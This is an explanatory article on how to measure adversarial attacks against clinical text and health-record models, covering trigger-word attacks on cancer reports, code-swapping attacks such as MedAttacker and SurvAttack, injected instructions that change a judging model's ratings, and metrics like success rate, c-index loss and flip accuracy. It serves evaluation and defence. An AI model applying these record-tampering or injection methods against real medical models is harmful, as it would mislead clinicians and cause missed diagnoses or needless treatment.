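A lung cancer report that ends in "breast breast breast" still describes lung cancer, so the correct label should stay the same. In another test, Fatehi and colleagues replaced every cancer name in the reports with "breast", and the score fell to 0.377. That result is less convincing, because a pathologist reading such a report might also conclude that the patient has breast cancer.

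The target was a convolutional network, which typically reads a few neighbouring words at a time. This may explain why 20 copies did no more damage than five, and why three copies of "breast" placed at random left a score of 0.719. A model with a different architecture might react differently to repeated words.

Filtering out the cancer names made the added words harmless and lowered the score on unaltered reports only to 0.954. However, the filter blocks only the words on its list, and an attacker running a real trigger search would look for others.

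Attack success rates on film reviews or news stories can't substitute for measurements on clinical text. The success of Liu and colleagues' universal suffixes depended heavily on the type of document, even against a single model. Discharge summaries differ from reviews and news stories in length and vocabulary, so a tester would have to run a new search for attacks on clinical notes and have clinicians check the altered texts.

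## How should success be measured on clinical data?

A success rate depends first on which patients are included in the denominator. Ye and colleagues report a 23.05% success rate for MedAttacker on the heart failure model HiTANet. This is 426 of all 1,848 test patients, including those the model had already misclassified, on whom the attack could not have succeeded.

### Which patients count?

Suppose a test set has N patients. The model is right about C of them before the attack, and the attack makes it wrong about S of those C. Studies then report one or more of these measures:

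- Success rate among correct predictions = S / C
- Success rate in the whole test set = S / N
- Robust accuracy = (C − S) / N

Ye and colleagues don't report HiTANet's accuracy on unaltered records, so C is unknown. These are the results for three supposed values:

| Supposed accuracy before the attack | S / N | S / C | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23.05% | 30.7% | 51.9% |
| 80% | 23.05% | 28.8% | 56.9% |
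| 90% | 23.05% | 25.6% | 66.9% |

Comparing the 23.05% with a rate from a study that divides by C would make MedAttacker look weaker than it is.

None of these measures is enough by itself. A quarter of the patients in the heart failure data have the disease, so a program that predicts "no heart failure" for everyone would be about 75% accurate. No attack can change its predictions, so its robust accuracy would also be about 75%, which is higher than in any row of the table, even though it would miss every case.

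*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 typed decision models on a set of 141 altered texts, none from patient records. GLiNER2.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 11.4% of the texts it had originally classified correctly. But it classified only 49.6% of the texts correctly before the attack and 46.8% afterwards. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had a higher attack success rate but remained far more accurate, going from 91.4% to 77.9%.

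GLiNER2.5's 46.8% is also slightly higher than its robust accuracy, which is 44.0%. The model classified 70 of the original texts correctly and misclassified 8 of those after the attack, leaving 62. The 46.8% includes four more texts that the model classified correctly only after the attack, and a real attacker would have left those unchanged.

For a targeted attack, the divisor should include only patients whom the model classified correctly and whose correct answer isn't already the target t:

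targeted success rate = patients whose answer becomes t / patients eligible for the attack

When there are many possible answers, an attack can change the model's answer far more often than it produces the answer the attacker wants. In one of Lan and colleagues' tests, injected instructions changed every rating that the model OpenJEV had originally got right for a set of AI agents' work logs, but only 10% of the ratings matched the attacker's target. A hospital that wants one particular billing code would care about how often the attack produces that code.

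A study should also state how many attempts it allows per patient. Suppose a tester makes four altered versions of each of two patients' records, and one of the eight misleads the model. The success rate is 50% if any successful version counts for the patient, and 12.5% if each version counts separately. The 50% figure suits an attacker who can keep resubmitting, and the 12.5% figure suits one who gets a single try and can't tell which version is best.

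### How much of a ranking is lost?

Survival models rank patients by predicted time, so they need a different measure. Two patients form a comparable pair if one had the event while the other was still being followed and hadn't had it. The model ranks the pair correctly if it predicts a shorter time for the first patient.

c-index = (correctly ranked pairs + ½ · tied pairs) / comparable pairs

loss of c-index = c-index before the attack − c-index after it

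SurvAttack, an attack by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, lowered DeepSurv's c-index by 0.6365. The first 0.1934 of that drop brought the c-index to 0.5, the level of random guessing, and the remaining 0.4431 reversed the ranking.

The drop in c-index also depends on which patients' records the attacker alters. When SurvAttack altered only the records of the 565 patients with an observed kidney injury, DeepSurv's c-index fell to 0.0889. Random edits to the same records lowered it to 0.4481, but random edits to only the 2,984 censored patients' records raised it to 0.7814. This could happen if random edits tend to lengthen predicted survival time, which moves the edited patients later in the ranking. A random baseline should therefore alter the same patients' records as the attack.

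The c-index is a poor measure of an attack on one person. A censored patient belongs to at most 565 comparable pairs. If every possible pair with an observed patient is comparable, there are about 1.85 million in total, so altering that patient's record could change the c-index by no more than 0.0003, even if it moved the patient from the back of the queue to the front. A test of queue-jumping should measure how many places the patient moves.

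### Intervals and paired comparisons

A different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different success rate. For a rate p measured on n patients, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

MedAttacker's 426 successes give an interval of 21.1% to 25.0% for its success rate. PWWS, the synonym attack that Ye and colleagues adapted for comparison, had 369 successes on the same model, which gives 18.1% to 21.8%. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle which attack is better, because both attacks ran on the same patients.

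A paired comparison uses this. Let b be the number of patients on whom only MedAttacker succeeded and c the number on whom only PWWS did. The difference between the two rates is (b − c) / n, and its 95% interval is

(b − c) / n ± 1.96 · √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

To judge which attack is better, we can use only the patients on whom exactly one of them succeeded. Ye and colleagues report just the total successes for each attack, so b and c are unknown, but we can calculate them for the two extreme cases. In one, MedAttacker succeeded on every patient on whom PWWS did. In the other, the attacks never succeeded on the same patient.

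| HiTANet's task | Successes, MedAttacker and PWWS | Difference in points | Interval with full overlap | Interval with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 426 and 369 | 3.1 | 2.3 to 3.9 | 0.1 to 6.1 |
| Dementia | 384 and 359 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.4 | −2.0 to 5.5 |

On heart failure, MedAttacker is ahead in both cases, though only just in the second. On dementia, the same totals could mean either a clear lead or no reliable difference, and publishing b and c would show which. The intervals also exclude variation between repeated runs of MedAttacker.

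Measures such as the c-index have no equally simple formula, but a paired bootstrap works for them. The tester draws a new sample from the test patients, with repeats allowed, scores both methods on it and records the difference. *Concept-Aware Learning Framework for Detecting Common Symptoms in Social Media Text* (Supranes, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared its models on 1,000 such samples.

### Is the original answer still correct?

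Some clinical labels describe the contents of the record, so an attacker's edits can change the correct label. For example, deleting the only mention of pneumonia from a discharge summary changes its correct ICD codes. Other labels describe what happened to the patient, such as whether they developed kidney injury. Editing the record can't change what happened, so every edit counts as preserving the label, even one that replaces the whole record with another patient's.

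The model's only input is the record, however, and an edited record may justify a different prediction. The false heart attack codes in SurvAttack are an example, because kidney injury is more common after a real heart attack. Suppose a patient's risk of kidney injury is 5% without a heart attack and 13% with one. If the false code raises the model's prediction from 5% to 13%, the model has used the code correctly and the error is in the record. If the prediction rises to 40%, the extra 27 points are the model's error. A tester could estimate how much of the increase is justified from real patients whose records contain the same codes.

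Both cases can harm a patient. Checking the entries would help with either, but a more robust model would help only with the second.

Studies have several ways to argue that an edit is harmless:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Few edits | Most of the record is unchanged | One code can change the prognosis |
| Same category of codes | The old and new codes are related | Related codes can exclude each other |
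| Encoder similarity | A neural network represents both records alike | The network may have weaknesses of its own |
| Clinicians' review | The record is believable, or the new prediction is unjustified | Reviewers may disagree or miss details |

A shared category is limited evidence that two codes are interchangeable. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues note that type 1 and type 2 diabetes have neighbouring codes but almost never occur in the same patient, and that one fracture can't be both open and closed. They therefore use a related code only if it appears in more than 75% of cases with the original code. This test is sensible for adding a code but poor for replacing one, because conditions that often occur together may be separate problems, and codes for nearly the same condition may never appear together if staff choose one or the other.

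An encoder similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the typical score for two unrelated patients. If that baseline were 0.95, the 0.96 that one record kept after SurvAttack's 11 edits would be weak evidence that the record had changed little. The attack also favours edits that keep the similarity high, so it may find changes that the encoder represents badly.

Neither Ye and colleagues nor Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues report a review by clinicians. In a good review, clinicians would rate a mix of altered and original records without being told which are which. They would judge whether each record could be real and what risk they would assign to the patient. They need to rate the originals too because they can't predict every death or kidney injury even from unaltered records, so when their estimate for an altered record doesn't match the recorded outcome, the edit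 may not be the cause.

Lan and colleagues used language models as reviewers. Two models answered each altered task without seeing the correct answer, and an attack counted as label-consistent only if both gave the original answer. The researchers made the altered texts by attacking Jev, then tried them on five other typed decision models:

| Model | Success rate, raw | Success rate, label-consistent |
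|---|---|---|
| Jev | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |

The check removed nearly half of the apparent successes against Jev and three quarters of those against AutoTrust. It also changed the ranking. Bosun looks the most robust by raw success rate but the second least robust by label-consistent rate, ahead of only Jev.

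The check can also reject valid attacks, because an altered text may mislead the reviewing models as well as the target. Labels that depend on future events pose another problem. Jev's rate fell from 85.9% to 19.7% on market forecasts, but the correct answer was a later price movement, which the reviewing models might have got wrong even from the unaltered text. Death and readmission are also future events, so a clinical version of the check should compare the reviewing models' answers before and after the edit.

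### Errors that occur without an attack

Some predictions change even when nobody searches for a harmful edit. Random edits measure how often this happens, and they rarely misled the models in MedAttacker's tests. Testing one random version of each patient's record shows how robust the model is to careless medical coding, while testing thousands per patient shows whether the attack's search works better than chance.

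If a model's answers vary between identical requests, the tester also needs to repeat the unaltered requests. Lan and colleagues sent each request to Jev eight times and counted a failure if any answer was wrong. The failure rate was between 0% and 10% in each of 16 groups of tasks.

On film reviews, repeating the request caused no failures and label-consistent attacks succeeded on 70.4% of texts, so the attacks clearly had an effect. On security incidents, the failure rate was 10.0% (3 of 30 requests) for both repetition and label-consistent attacks. The raw attack success rate was 26.7%, but the label-consistent result gives no evidence that the attacks did more harm than repeating the request.

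### Changes that a model should notice

Adversarial tests reward a model for keeping its answer when the input changes, so a model that ignores important information can do well on them. Minimal pairs test for this fault. The two texts in a pair differ in one detail that changes the correct answer, and the model has to get both right.

flip accuracy = pairs with both answers correct / all pairs

On yes-or-no questions, a model that gives the same answer to both texts scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

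Supranes and colleagues used minimal pairs to test models that look for current symptoms in social media posts. One post describes a headache that the writer brought back from a trip and adds that it is "completely gone now". A RoBERTa model with ordinary training still predicted a headache. The researchers also trained a version to predict both symptoms and details such as their timing, using extra examples in which a language model had changed both.

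| Detail that differs | Flip accuracy, ordinary training | Flip accuracy, extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom stated directly or absent | 83.8% | 87.7% |
| Symptom implied or absent | 60.7% | 67.0% |
| Full or partial recovery | 7.7% | 82.4% |
| Recent or past symptom | 5.9% | 91.4% |
| Hypothetical or suspected symptom | 12.7% | 86.2% |

The ordinary test hardly showed this difference, with an average F1 score across the symptoms of 0.871 after ordinary training and 0.880 after the extra training. Despite its clinical training, ClinicalBERT did even worse than RoBERTa on the pairs, with an overall flip accuracy of 15.1% compared with 34.2%.

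Language models wrote the pairs, so some may be faulty. Two people checked samples of 100 texts, and both recognised the intended detail in 98 texts about recovery, 95 about timing and only 74 about uncertainty. Faulty pairs therefore can't explain the very low scores on recovery and timing, but the uncertainty score is less reliable.

These were short social media posts, so the results may not carry over to hospital notes, but the method would. A tester could pair "no sign of stroke" with "sign of stroke", or a heart attack this morning with one ten years ago, and report the flip accuracy next to the attack success rate. If a model does well on only one of these measures, it may be ignoring details that matter or changing its prediction because of details that don't.

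### Missed illness, false alarms and treatment

MedAttacker's 426 successes combine two kinds of error. If the test set has the same share of heart failure as the full dataset, it contains about 462 patients with the disease and 1,386 without. At one extreme, all 426 successes would be missed illness, and the attack would have hidden the disease in 92% of the patients who had it. At the other, all would be false alarms, affecting 31% of the patients without it. Both extremes give the same 23.05%, so studies should report two rates:

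- Missed illness = ill patients whom the attack makes look healthy / ill patients whom the model had identified
- False alarms = healthy patients whom the attack makes look ill / healthy patients whom the model had cleared

An attack can change a model's label without changing a patient's treatment. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering a risk score from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success, although a doctor might respond to both scores in the same way. A large change in the score can also leave the label unchanged. In one of Lan and colleagues' image tests, blurring a picture of parcels lowered a model's probability for the correct answer from 98.7% to 68.5% without changing its answer. If a hospital acted only on predictions above 90%, a similar drop could leave a patient untreated, even though the attack would count as a failure.

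To measure the consequences, a tester has to write down what each score leads to, such as a scan, a referral or an earlier hospital bed, and count how many of these decisions the attack changes. Staff may override the model, so the count estimates the harm only if they follow the model's scores.

### A worked report

In this invented example, a tester reports an attack on a heart failure model by a clinic that can edit diagnosis codes from its own visits. The test set has 2,000 patients, 500 of them with heart failure.

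| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Access | Probabilities to two decimals, but no weights or training data |
| Queries | Up to 2,000 per patient; success rate of 6.0% after 100, 12.5% after 500 and 15.0% after 2,000 |
| Budget | Up to three code swaps, only in the clinic's own visits |
| Feasibility | 271 altered records misled the model; 31 contained contradictory codes and don't count |
| Divisor | The 1,600 patients whom the model classified correctly before the attack |
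| Success rate | 240 of 1,600, or 15.0% (95% interval 13.3–16.7%) |
| Robust accuracy | 1,360 of 2,000, or 68.0% |
| Random-edit baseline | 32 of 1,600, or 2.0%, with one random version per patient and the same edit limit |
| Paired difference | 13.0 points (11.2–14.8); 220 patients misled only by the attack, 12 only by random edits |
| Missed illness | 105 of 350, or 30.0% (25.2–34.8%) |
| False alarms | 135 of 1,250, or 10.8% (9.1–12.5%) |
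| Reviewer agreement | Two clinicians agreed on 88 of 100 successful records: new prediction unjustified in 70, justified in 18 |
| Clinical consequence | 62 patients would lose a heart scan they need, and 120 would get one they don't need |

Some of the 88% agreement is due to chance. If each clinician called 76 of the 100 predictions unjustified, they would agree on about 64 of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.88 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.67.

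The review also lowers the success rate. If 70% of the 240 successes are real model errors, the rate falls from 15.0% to 10.5%, or to 12.3% if the 12 disputed records also count as errors. Because only 100 records were reviewed, the 70% has an interval of 61% to 79%, so reviewing more records would be more useful than reporting the success rate to more decimal places.

The two error rates matter most to the hospital. Before the attack, the model found 350 of the 500 patients with heart failure, or 70%. Under attack, it found 245, or 49%.
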